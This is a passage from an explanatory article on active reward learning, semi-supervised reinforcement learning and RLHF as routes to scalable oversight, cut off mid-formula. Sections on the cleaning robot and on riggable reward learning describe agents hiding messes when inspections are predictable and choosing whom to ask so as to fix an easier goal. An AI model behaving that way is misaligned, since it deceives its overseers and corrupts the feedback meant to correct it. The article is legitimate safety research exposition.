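# Active reward learning and semi-supervised reinforcement learning for scalable oversight

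## How robots came to ask people for ratings, 2009 to 2014

Active reward learning and semi-supervised reinforcement learning are two ways to train a machine when people have to judge its behaviour but can't judge all of it. In active reward learning, the training algorithm picks which pieces of behaviour people judge. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the machine learns from many attempts at a task, but people judge only a few of them. Roboticists developed active reward learning because rating a robot takes a person's time. From 2016, AI safety researchers adopted both ideas as possible ways to achieve scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems well when good judgement of their behaviour is scarce, expensive or more than a person can manage unaided.

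Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A robot hand learning to pick up a small box, for example, chooses its movements by a rule called its policy. One complete attempt, from open hand to lifted or dropped box, is an episode (roboticists also say rollout). Each episode is given a number, the reward, that measures how well the attempt went. The training algorithm then shifts the policy towards movements that led to high rewards.

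In chess, the rules determine the reward, but nobody has a reliable formula for scoring a robot's grasp. Robotics researchers have written many measures of grasp stability, but Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) point out in *Active Reward Learning* that grasps built on those measures do worse than grasps that people teach by physically guiding the robot. A person watching the hand can usually tell a good grasp from a bad one. This judgement is called a reward label, and a request for one is called a query. Labelling every episode by hand would be slow, so researchers use the labels to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts the label a person would give. The training algorithm can then use the predictions for episodes that nobody rated.

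Active learning is the study of how to choose which examples a person should label, such as which episodes to rate. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) gives a toy example in which a classifier has to tell apart two clouds of points, 400 points in all, with a budget of 30 labels. The classifier got 70% right when the 30 points were picked at random, and 90% when they were picked by uncertainty sampling, which chooses the points the classifier is least certain about. Query-by-committee trains several models on the same labels and picks the case on which they disagree most. Expected model change picks the case whose label would alter the model most.

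Semi-supervised learning needs fewer labels because it also learns from unlabelled cases. If the points fall into two clear clumps, one label per clump may be enough to classify them all. This works only if the way the points are distributed is related to their labels. If it isn't, the unlabelled data can make the classifier worse. In self-training, the simplest version, the model labels the cases it is most confident about and then trains on those labels. Settles describes active and semi-supervised learning as approaching the same problem from opposite directions, and people often combine them. The grasping system of Daniel and colleagues combines them in a sense, because only a few episodes are rated but the policy learns from all of them.

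### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

The first active method for learning rewards asked people for demonstrations, not ratings. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from inverse reinforcement learning, which runs the usual process backwards: given examples of good behaviour, it infers the reward function that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. A robot with a different body can then pursue the same goal in its own way. The trouble is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. (A reward that is equal everywhere fits any behaviour at all.)

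Lopes and colleagues work with a probability distribution over reward functions. They assume that in a situation, or state, x, the demonstrator picks action a with probability proportional to exp(η Q*(x, a)). Q*(x, a) is the total future reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less, and η sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. After each demonstrated action, they use Bayes's rule to raise the probability of reward functions under which that action was a good choice and lower the probability of the others.

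Lopes and colleagues decide where to ask for help by comparing the policies that different reward functions imply. They don't use uncertainty about the reward directly, because the distribution covers whole reward functions and doesn't single out states. That uncertainty can also be irrelevant to what the agent should do. In a state with only one available action, for example, the policy is the same under every reward function. Their algorithm samples reward functions from the distribution, works out the policy for each, and checks at every state how widely those policies differ in the probability they give each action. To measure this, it sorts the probabilities into bins and computes the entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when every sample lands in the same bin. The algorithm then asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest entropy, averaged over actions. It uses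 the answer to update the distribution and repeats the process.

A worked example has 21 positions on a line from −1 to 1, two actions (left and right), and a reward that peaks at 0.15. The opening demonstration covers only the three positions at each end. The algorithm then asks about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which is roughly how a person would search for the peak by repeatedly halving the interval.

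On bigger problems, the gains depended on the structure of the reward. In a 15 × 15 grid with one unknown goal square, the method needed about a third as many demonstrations as random querying to reach the same accuracy. In a 10 × 10 grid where every square had its own unrelated reward, it had no apparent advantage. When there is a single goal, learning the right move in one square helps locate the goal, which helps predict the right moves elsewhere. When rewards are unrelated, a demonstration in one square reveals little about the others, so it hardly matters which square the algorithm asks about. All of these tests were simulations.

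The entropy rule can also score a state highly because the demonstrator's exact action probabilities are uncertain there, even though the best action is already clear. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes this flaw. A demonstration in that state takes up the person's time without changing the learned policy. The paper's replacement rule scores a starting state by how much a demonstration from it should reveal about the learned policy's mistakes. An earlier paper by the same group, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shows a more severe failure in a related 2023 rule, which chooses states by how random the expert's next action looks. The test world contains a "jail" square that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert chooses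 randomly, and the rule asked for demonstrations only from jail. More data can't remove that randomness. A useful query has to target epistemic uncertainty, which is the kind that more data would remove.

### Why ratings

A practical drawback of demonstrations is that someone has to be able to perform the task with the robot's body. Daniel and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt give the example of teaching a robot to throw a basketball. They wanted the person to judge the robot's attempts instead of demonstrating the task.

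Earlier systems had used rankings, typically by showing a person the best attempt so far next to a new one and asking which was better. Daniel and colleagues grant that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute ones, but object that a choice between two attempts carries only one bit of information. They cite the psychologist George Miller, whose 1956 review put people's capacity to distinguish stimuli that vary along a single dimension at between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, or about three to fifteen levels. A numerical rating also lets a person express that one grasp is far better than another, but ratings are noisy because people give them inconsistently.

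The evidence for this argument is only suggestive. Miller's figures come from judgements of simple stimuli, and the 2014 experiments did not directly compare ratings with rankings. Much of the later work on learning from human feedback asked people for comparisons instead of ratings.

### The reward model and its uncertainty

Daniel and colleagues model the noise in the ratings. They first reduce each episode to a few numbers, the outcome o. For the robot hand, these are the strengths of the forces at the fingertips. They then treat a person's rating of o as f(o) plus random error with mean zero and variance β, where f(o) is the person's underlying opinion of the outcome.

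To estimate f they use a Gaussian process, a method that predicts the value at a new point from the values at similar points and attaches a variance to the prediction. Similarity between two outcomes is

k(o, o′) = θ₀² exp(−‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁²),

which is largest for identical outcomes and fades to zero as they move apart. Given a list R of past ratings, the predicted reward and its variance for a new outcome are

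μ(o) = kᵀK⁻¹R  and  σ²(o) = k(o, o) − kᵀK⁻¹k.

Here k on its own is the list of similarities between the new outcome and the rated ones, and K holds the similarities among the rated outcomes, with β added along its diagonal. The prediction is a weighted sum of past ratings. If the new outcome is far from every rated one, the similarities approach zero, so the prediction also approaches zero and the variance approaches its maximum, θ₀².

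Training alternates between the policy and the reward model:

1. The robot runs a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. An acquisition function scores the outcomes seen so far and nominates the one with the highest score.
3. If the nominee passes two tests, the robot repeats that episode in front of the person, who rates it. The Gaussian process takes in the rating and the acquisition function nominates again.
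4. Once a nominee fails, the questions stop for this round. The policy update uses the predicted rewards μ(o), and the next batch begins.

An acquisition function is a score that ranks possible queries by how useful their answers are expected to be. The term comes from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding a function's maximum when each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources. *Thinking inside the box* (2022), a tutorial on the subject, describes the score at a point as the benefit of evaluating the function there. Since the aim is to find a maximum, these scores favour points with a high predicted value as well as uncertain ones. That suits grasping, where the exact rating of a very bad grasp doesn't matter.

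Daniel and colleagues tried four of them. Probability of improvement is the chance that an outcome beats the best one so far, Φ((μ(o) − f(o*) − ξ)/σ(o)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, o* the best rated outcome and ξ a small margin. Expected improvement also takes into account how large the gain would be. The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of σ(o) to μ(o). The fourth, a hedging scheme, switches among the others according to how well the outcomes they proposed have done. In simulation, all four reached similar final performance but needed very different numbers of queries. The upper confidence bound required many ratings. Probability of improvement required the fewest and ended up slightly behind on reward, and the team chose it for the real robot.

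Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can evaluate any point, but the robot can only ask for ratings of outcomes it has already produced. This is because nobody knows which finger movements would produce a particular pattern of forces, or whether the hand could produce that pattern at all.

That leaves the two tests. If the highest-scoring outcome already has a rating, the algorithm asks nothing more in that round; it doesn't move on to the runner-up. And if the outcome has no rating, the algorithm asks only when

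σ(o)/√β > λ.

The numerator is the model's uncertainty about the outcome, √β is the typical size of the rater's inconsistency, and λ is a threshold that the user sets. (The paper's pseudocode divides by β, but the square root fits the running text and the units better.) By the formulas above, a single rating reduces the variance at that outcome to θ₀²β/(θ₀² + β), which is always below β. So if λ is at least 1, a grasp nearly identical to one already rated never triggers a query, however high its score. Without the threshold, the algorithm could keep asking about grasps that seem better only because the ratings are noisy.

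The policy has to stay near the rated outcomes. If an update jumped to a completely new way of grasping, the reward model would have no ratings near the new outcomes, and the old ratings would be wasted. Daniel and colleagues therefore update the policy with relative entropy policy search, which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between one policy and the next. As the policy gradually changes, the robot has to request ratings of its newer grasps, because the reward model could learn very little about good grasps from ratings of the first clumsy attempts.

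### What happened on the arm and the hand

In the simulated task, a five-jointed arm learned 100 policy parameters to reach a target. The true reward was known (1000 minus 100 times the distance to the target), so a program could supply the ratings by adding noise with a standard deviation of 20. Over ten runs per setting, performance stayed stable up to λ = 1.3. Raising λ to 1.5 cut the number of queries by about half but reduced performance moderately. Performance was degrading at λ = 2, and changing λ by an order of magnitude stopped the arm from learning the task. Never moving on to the runner-up saved many queries without reducing the final reward.

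The outcome features account for much of the method's efficiency. When Daniel and colleagues dropped them and applied Bayesian optimisation directly to the 100 parameters, it found no good solution within 50 ratings. They also compared ratings with inverse reinforcement learning, on a task where the arm's path had to pass through set points. With one point, five ratings beat five demonstrations (a reward of 995 against 983). With two points, five demonstrations beat five ratings (994 against 971), but twenty ratings did slightly better than twenty demonstrations (999 against 996). Demonstrations can evidently work better than ratings when the task is harder and very few of either can be collected.

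The real robot was a five-fingered hand with 15 joints, mounted on an arm. It had to grasp a small cardboard box, weighted with metal bars to 350 grams, with no camera and no information about the object. Each of three trials ran for 150 episodes, in ten batches of 15, and a person rated grasps on a scale from −1000 to 1000. The team set λ to 3, so the robot would ask for far fewer ratings than it would with the values that worked best in simulation.

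The hand learned a successful grasp in all three trials, with 6 ratings in the first, 12 in the second and 27 in the third. The third trial was going well until about episode 80, when the end joint of the thumb failed and the learned grasp stopped working. As the policy moved towards a different grasp, the fingertip forces entered a region with no ratings, where the variance was high, so queries rose sharply without anyone having to report the failure. Even so, the person rated fewer than a fifth of the episodes.

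For comparison, the team hand-coded a reward from the same fingertip forces, aiming for a certain total force. The robot trained on this reward picked up the box reliably by the end of two trials and in ten of 15 grasps at the end of a third trial, but it didn't keep the box in its original orientation. The human rater cared about orientation, which is hard to express as a formula over fingertip forces. Daniel and colleagues call the hand-coded reward naive, so the result doesn't rule out a better formula. It does show that the rater could use a handful of ratings to convey a requirement that was awkward to program.

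They then reused the six ratings from the first trial to train the hand on a wooden pestle of similar size but different shape. In the one trial they ran, the hand learned to grasp the pestle reliably with no new ratings.

A year later, the same group published *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015). Its algorithm scores an outcome by simulating possible ratings of it, updating the policy with and without them, and measuring how much the two resulting policies differ. It skips ratings that would sharpen the reward model but leave the policy unchanged, which addresses the weakness Bajgar and colleagues later found in the entropy rule. In a simulated pendulum swing-up task, the algorithm needed less than half as many queries as probability of improvement, and a real robot learned the swing with about eight ratings on average.

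These are striking numbers from very few trials, and they depended on favourable conditions. The researchers chose the outcome features themselves, and a model given only fingertip forces can't learn a preference about anything those forces don't reflect. Daniel and colleagues state in the 2015 paper that the human raters were the papers' own authors, and they leave non-expert raters to future work. Most importantly, the rater could recognise a good grasp on sight. The method treats human error as random variation around a correct opinion, so it averages out over more ratings. If a rater consistently erred in the same direction, the reward model would be confidently wrong, and neither test would reveal it.

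## Sparse reward labels as an AI safety problem, from 2016

Daniel and colleagues chose their queries carefully to save a rater's time. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher at UC Berkeley, gave a different reason for training with few labels. In an informal essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, he argued that the fewer labels an algorithm needs, the more can be spent on each one, and so the more careful each judgement can be.

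Suppose that judging an episode costs ten times as much as running it. If people label every episode, training costs 11 times as much as running the episodes alone. Labelling one episode in ten doubles the cost, and labelling one in a hundred adds only 10%. In general, labelling a fraction f of the episodes, at k times the cost of running one, multiplies the total by 1 + kf. An algorithm that could learn from one label per thousand episodes could therefore use judgements that cost 100 times as much as an episode for the same extra 10%. These figures assume that sparse labels don't slow learning down. If learning from one label in ten took three times as many episodes, the total would be six times the original cost.

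Developers can't avoid this labelling work by building one big dataset and reusing it, as they do for image classification. Christiano explains why in *Efficient feedback*, using the example of a system that answers questions. Training it to match a database of human answers penalises good answers that differ from the human ones. People could score the system's own answers instead, but those scores are specific to that system, and it produces new answers that need scoring as it learns. Christiano thought methods with a lot of human interaction tended to be better for keeping AI under control, so the amount of feedback required was an obstacle to the methods he most wanted to see. He suggested training a reward model and drawing on active and semi-supervised learning.

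### The cleaning robot

Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which brought the problem to a wider audience. The paper listed scalable oversight among five research problems and illustrated it with a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot would maximise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend hours on every training episode, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Those signals miss things the user cares about. For example, the robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone, and asking everyone in the office what they've lost is only practical now and then.

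Amodei and colleagues define semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a setting where the agent sees its reward on only some timesteps or episodes but is evaluated on all of them. In the passive version, the visible rewards are chosen at random. In the active version, which they consider the most interesting, the agent requests the rewards that would help it most, and the aim is to limit both the number of requests and total training time. Training only on the labelled episodes provides a baseline, but it is very slow. A good algorithm would learn almost as quickly and robustly as if people had labelled everything.

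*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests several ways to use the unlabelled episodes. One is to train a reward model, much as Daniel and colleagues did for grasping, but give less weight to its uncertain predictions. Active learning could further reduce the number of labels needed. Unlabelled episodes also show which states follow which actions, and an agent can use this to build a better model of its environment or to improve its estimates of how much future reward each state leads to.

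The simplest proposed experiments test whether an agent can learn to balance a pole nearly as fast with rewards on a random 10% of episodes as it would with rewards on every episode, and whether it can learn an Atari game from a few direct reward signals by working out that the on-screen score predicts them. Harder variants let the agent tamper with the displayed score without changing the real one, or make it pause the game to see the score. Later experiments would move to robot locomotion or industrial control, with people supplying the rewards.

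Reading the score off the screen is an example of learning a proxy, an easily observed signal that predicts the real reward. Amodei and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way would have an incentive to be transparent. If the real reward comes from a detailed inspection, hiding a mess under the rug makes the user look happy without raising the reward. It also makes the user's reaction less useful for predicting the reward, so the agent should avoid hiding messes.

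This argument depends on the real reward being reliable. If the inspector doesn't lift the rug, a hidden mess receives full reward and training reinforces the hiding. The robot must also be unable to predict inspections, or it could clean properly when it expects one and hide the mess the rest of the time. Sparse labels can also miss rare behaviour. If the robot hides a mess in 1% of episodes and people inspect a random 1%, an inspector will find a hidden mess about once in 10,000 episodes.

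### When whole settings have no reward

The first practical algorithm called semi-supervised reinforcement learning instead divided the labels by setting. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) assumed that the reward is available in a few settings, such as a laboratory, and missing everywhere else. A self-driving car, for example, might get rewards on closed courses but not on city streets. The agent can practise without limit in the labelled settings, but they are too narrow to teach it everything it needs.

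Their method, called S3G, first trains a policy in the labelled settings in the normal way. It then treats that policy's own episodes as demonstrations and applies a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The method assumes that an episode τ with total reward R(τ) occurs with probability

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The agent tries the task in the unlabelled settings, and S3G adjusts a learned reward function so that the earlier successes score highly compared with the new attempts. It then updates the policy to earn more of this learned reward, collects new attempts and repeats. No human supplies a demonstration at any stage.

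Finn and colleagues tested S3G on four simulated tasks and measured how often each policy succeeded across a wide range of conditions:

| Task | Trained only where rewards exist | S3G | True reward available everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around a taller obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with an arm of varying mass | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| Reaching for a target seen in an image | 69% | 92% | 100% |
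| Cheetah-like robot jumping a higher wall | 56% | 79% | 86% |

S3G beat the ordinary policy on every task. The simpler alternative, fitting a reward model directly to the labels, did worse than the ordinary policy on the obstacle task (29%) and the varying-mass task (60%), though it reached 73% on the jump. Strangely, S3G twice beat a policy trained with the true reward. The paper attributes this to the learned reward giving more helpful guidance along the way. That is plausible, but it means the last column isn't an upper bound on performance, and a score of 36% suggests that the true reward was hard to learn from in that task.

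S3G isn't an active method, because the researchers decide before training which settings have rewards and the agent never requests one. The definition of semi-supervised RL in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* allows for labelling a random sample of all episodes, which would eventually show people some of the reward model's mistakes. In S3G, nobody judges episodes from the unlabelled settings, so mistakes in the inferred reward there stay uncorrected.

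### Paying to see the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a 2016 workshop, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study how many reward labels an agent should request when each one has a cost. At every step, the agent picks an action and decides whether to incur a cost c to see the resulting reward. It receives the reward either way. Its goal is to maximise total reward, seen and unseen, minus the total query cost.

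They start with the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several slot machines with unknown average payouts. The agent learns nothing from a pull unless it pays to see the payout, so the best plan is to pay for a while and then stop for good. If seeing a payout wasn't worth the price this round, it won't be next round, when the agent knows no more and has less time left to use the information.

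The hard part is deciding when to stop querying. An agent stops too early if it weighs the penalty for the next query against only the improvement expected from that query. Suppose arm A has paid out on 7 of 10 observed pulls and arm B on 5 of 10. A would still lead if the next observed pull of B succeeded (6 of 11) or the next observed pull of A failed (7 of 11). Since no single result can change its choice, the agent values the next query at zero, even though seven successes in a row would put B ahead.

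Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate m̂, the number of consecutive queries needed for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. The agent keeps paying only if

c·m̂ < α × expected regret,

where the expected regret is the reward it expects to lose by committing to its current favourite for all the remaining rounds, and α is a setting that makes it more or less eager to ask. In the example, their formula puts m̂ at 10. If each query costs 2, the agent compares a price of 20 with what it stands to lose. With α at 1 and an expected loss of 0.03 per round, it would keep asking with 1,000 rounds left (a loss of 30) and stop with 500 left (a loss of 15). In simulations the rule never quite beat the best competing algorithm, but it held up better when the query cost changed.

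When an agent loses a fixed amount c each time it observes a reward, the worst-case regret of the best possible algorithm over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) for an ordinary bandit. At n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000. The exponents follow from a rough calculation. Telling apart two arms whose averages differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses Δ, so the test loses about 1/Δ in total. When the agent also loses c per observation, whatever the size of Δ, the test loses about c/Δ². Skipping the test risks losing nΔ. The worst case is the Δ at which testing and skipping lose the same amount, which gives regret proportional to n^(1/2) for the ordinary bandit and n^(2/3) when observations carry the loss c.

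In tasks with many states, an agent can save queries by not querying rewards that its choices can't change. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for being there can't improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues built a test environment shaped like a long Y, where only the two states at the end of the fork are worth querying. Algorithms that estimated the value of each state's reward separately did best there. In a simple chain of states, they queried too often and did worse than algorithms that simulated different query budgets. When queries were expensive, never querying did remarkably well in the chain. The experiments were small, and the paper doesn't present them as a rigorous evaluation.

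### Rewards that nobody is there to give

An agent can't always get a reward label by asking for one. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. Spilling water on the floor is just as bad when nobody is home, but the robot gets no feedback. The framework adds a monitor, a separate process with its own states and penalties, which determines whether the agent sees each reward. The setting where an agent can see the reward by accepting a fixed penalty is a special case. The monitor might also be a sensor with a flat battery, or a person the robot has to go and find.

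Many standard algorithms explore by optimism, assuming untried options are good until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails when rewards can be hidden. In its example, an agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin at the far end, and it sees a coin's value only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. Both coins start with the same optimistic value, so the agent takes the nearer one. It never sees the reward, so its estimate never falls and it keeps taking the small coin forever. The paper fixes this by regularly sending the agent to whatever it has tried least, regardless of expected reward, and doing so less often as experience builds up. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) gave the first bound for this setting on performance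 after a finite amount of experience. Its algorithm approaches the best worst-case policy even when some rewards are never observable.

These results cover small environments in which the agent can keep a table of every state. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table with neural networks and trained a simulated robot to water plants. When only half the room was monitored, a learned reward model generalized to the other half, and the robot watered plants properly in both. When the researchers added cacti, which the robot shouldn't water, to the unmonitored half only, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants.

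To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models on the monitored data. Each update sampled ten of these models and improved the policy's reward under the one that scored it lowest. This time the monitored half included cacti, and the unmonitored half had several kinds of unfamiliar plant. A robot with a single reward model watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, and the cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often. Both still watered the familiar plants. Caution reduces the damage from a bad guess, but it doesn't establish whether an unfamiliar plant needs water, and the robot in this test had no way to request that information.

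### What if nobody can judge?

All of these methods assume that someone can give the right label, even if labels are expensive. Asking about fewer pieces of code doesn't help if nobody can tell whether a piece of code contains a subtle backdoor. Many researchers use the term scalable oversight for situations in which people may not be able to give the right label. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 conference paper, models the chance of successful oversight as depending on the capabilities of the overseer and the system it oversees.

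AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in 2024, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, that this focuses on the less central case. He expects AI systems to take many actions that people could understand individually if they spent long enough on each. Oversight is then limited by the budget for each action, and better techniques give better judgement for the same money. He concedes that the distinction between the two cases disappears for actions so subtle that checking one would use up a project's entire budget. But he thinks much of the risk comes from early systems that aren't far beyond human ability. If large models learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer labels than developers do now and spend far more on each.

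Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested that trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained the language model Llama-3 8B on two-way classification questions, using a mixture of correct labels at a notional $1 each and error-prone labels from a much smaller model at $0.10 each. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels. Between about $256 and $512 a mixture worked best, and from about $1,000 upwards it was best to spend nearly all the money on correct labels. A larger version of Llama needed fewer correct labels to reach high accuracy, which is weak evidence for Shlegeris's guess. Reserving the correct labels for the examples the model was least sure about helped at only one of the budgets tested, $257, where it raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

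This supports spending more on each label when the budget allows, but it can't answer the original objection. The $1 labels were correct by construction, so the experiment assumed a competent evaluator. Needing fewer labels makes longer inspections or more expert inspectors more affordable. Where no expert is good enough, the usual proposal is to give the evaluator AI assistance. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* points out that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem, because the case for trusting the new system depends on trusting the assistant. The same post expects the total supply of human labour to be too small for robust alignment, so learning from fewer labels would still be necessary even with excellent evaluators.

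### When the agent chooses whom to ask

Active methods have a further problem, because an agent that chooses its questions may also be able to choose its answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever answer comes back. In the paper's model, success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. The child learns nothing by asking and has in effect picked the easier goal.

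Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it should expect to learn. A stricter requirement than being unriggable is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function is a fact about the world and the agent's questions only reveal it. For example, if a child's parents are certain to agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks.

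In the experiment, simulated agents trained on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Even when the agent already knew that its mother would say banker, it went to ask her before collecting the money, because only her actual answer would make money the official goal. The detour reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided them and went straight for the money. Without an answer, its goal stayed an even mixture of the two careers, and the money scored 4.9 under that mixture. Under the goal the parents would have given it, the money scored −0.1, and fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

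The bandit and monitoring frameworks above assume that the agent can't influence the reward. The reward exists whether or not the agent observes it, so avoiding a query can't improve it. The grasping robot had some protection too, because a fixed acquisition function chose the queries and the policy received no reward for influencing them. This protection weakens if evaluators disagree and the agent can choose between them, or if it can phrase a question to get a favourable answer. Even if the agent has no incentive to manipulate feedback, actively selected queries aren't a representative sample of its behaviour. Developers can reserve part of the label budget for random checks that the agent can't predict, but catching rare faults this way takes many labels. It takes about 300 random labels to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 1% of episodes.

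*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists, as one defence, training the reward model in advance and then freezing it, but a frozen model can't learn from later mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual goal, in which the agent pursues the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed default behaviour, such as always asking the mother. The agent can still gather evidence about what that reward function would have been, but can't change it. This fixed the problems in their grid, where the default was easy to specify. They warn that a learning process people can modify while it's running will almost certainly be riggable, so developers would have to decide a great deal before training starts.

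## Choosing which comparisons to ask for in deep reinforcement learning and robotics, 2017 to 2022

The grasping robot needed only a handful of ratings because researchers had already reduced each grasp to a few fingertip forces. In a video game, the reward model starts from raw pixels and has to learn from people's judgements which of them matter. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this with neural networks and a few hours of human time in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The team, mostly from the AI labs OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people two short clips and asked which was better. Researchers now call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

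### Fitting a reward model to choices

The policy acts and learns from predicted rewards while people compare pairs of clips of its behaviour and the reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far. Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person picks the better clip or calls a tie. If they answer "can't tell", the system discards the pair.

The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If these numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

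P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Elo system for rating chess players. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 3 and 1 give the same probability, 88%, as totals of 103 and 101. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual answers more probable, with a penalty of −log P for each answer. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the person picks the first clip and 2.13 if they pick the second. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95% and limits the penalty from a careless click.

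To choose the pairs, they train three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. The system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs from the agent's latest behaviour, gets a prediction from each model, and sends people the pairs on which the predictions vary most. This measure, called ensemble disagreement, replaces the variance that Daniel and colleagues got from a Gaussian process.

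Suppose the three models put the probability that a person prefers the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the variance is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²)/3, or about 0.107. For another pair, all three models give 0.5, perhaps because the clips are equally good, so the variance is zero. The average prediction is equally uncertain for both pairs, but only the first shows epistemic uncertainty, because the models make different predictions after training on the existing labels. A new label for that pair would help to settle which model is right. Ensemble disagreement is only a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, though. Three similar networks trained on overlapping data can make the same mistake, and the variance is then low on pairs where a label would help.

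### How much the selection rule helped

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as perfect simulated answers. Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent learned most of the seven games to some degree, but never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

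It isn't clear that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement helped much. Christiano and colleagues reran the experiments with randomly chosen pairs, using simulated answers, and concluded that their selection method was a "crude approximation" that made performance worse on some tasks. The timing of the questions mattered more. When they collected all the labels at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early labels covered only the behaviour of an untrained agent, so they were a poor guide to what a better player should do.

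The same experiments also provide evidence on whether to ask for ratings or comparisons, which the 2014 grasping work didn't test. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to the exact total reward of each clip, probably because rewards varied so much in scale. On Atari, neither was consistently better. The ratings in this test had no human noise, so it doesn't show which kind of question people answer more reliably, but the team did find that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores.

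A year later, a team that included three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper dropped the selection rule. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) chose clips uniformly at random, because ensemble disagreement hadn't improved on random choice and slowed down the reward model's updates. Starting the agent off with expert demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long exploration before any points appear, comparisons alone produced no progress, because without demonstrations the agent never did anything worth comparing. A selection rule couldn't have solved this problem, since it can only choose among the clips the agent produces.

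Choosing comparisons well would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a training run cost about $25. Halving the labels would have saved $18 out of $61. But if each comparison had needed ten minutes of an expert's time, the same 5,000 labels would have taken 833 hours, and a good selection rule would have saved far more.

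### Questions that people can answer

Meanwhile, roboticists were working on selection rules for much smaller problems, where they could do the probability calculations properly. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) is about learning how people like a car to drive. In this line of work, the reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights ω. Each answer lowers the probability of weights that would have made that answer unlikely.

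Their rule, volume removal, picks the question expected to eliminate the most probability. If P̄(q) is the probability of answer q, averaged over all plausible weights, the expected amount removed is

1 − Σ P̄(q)²,

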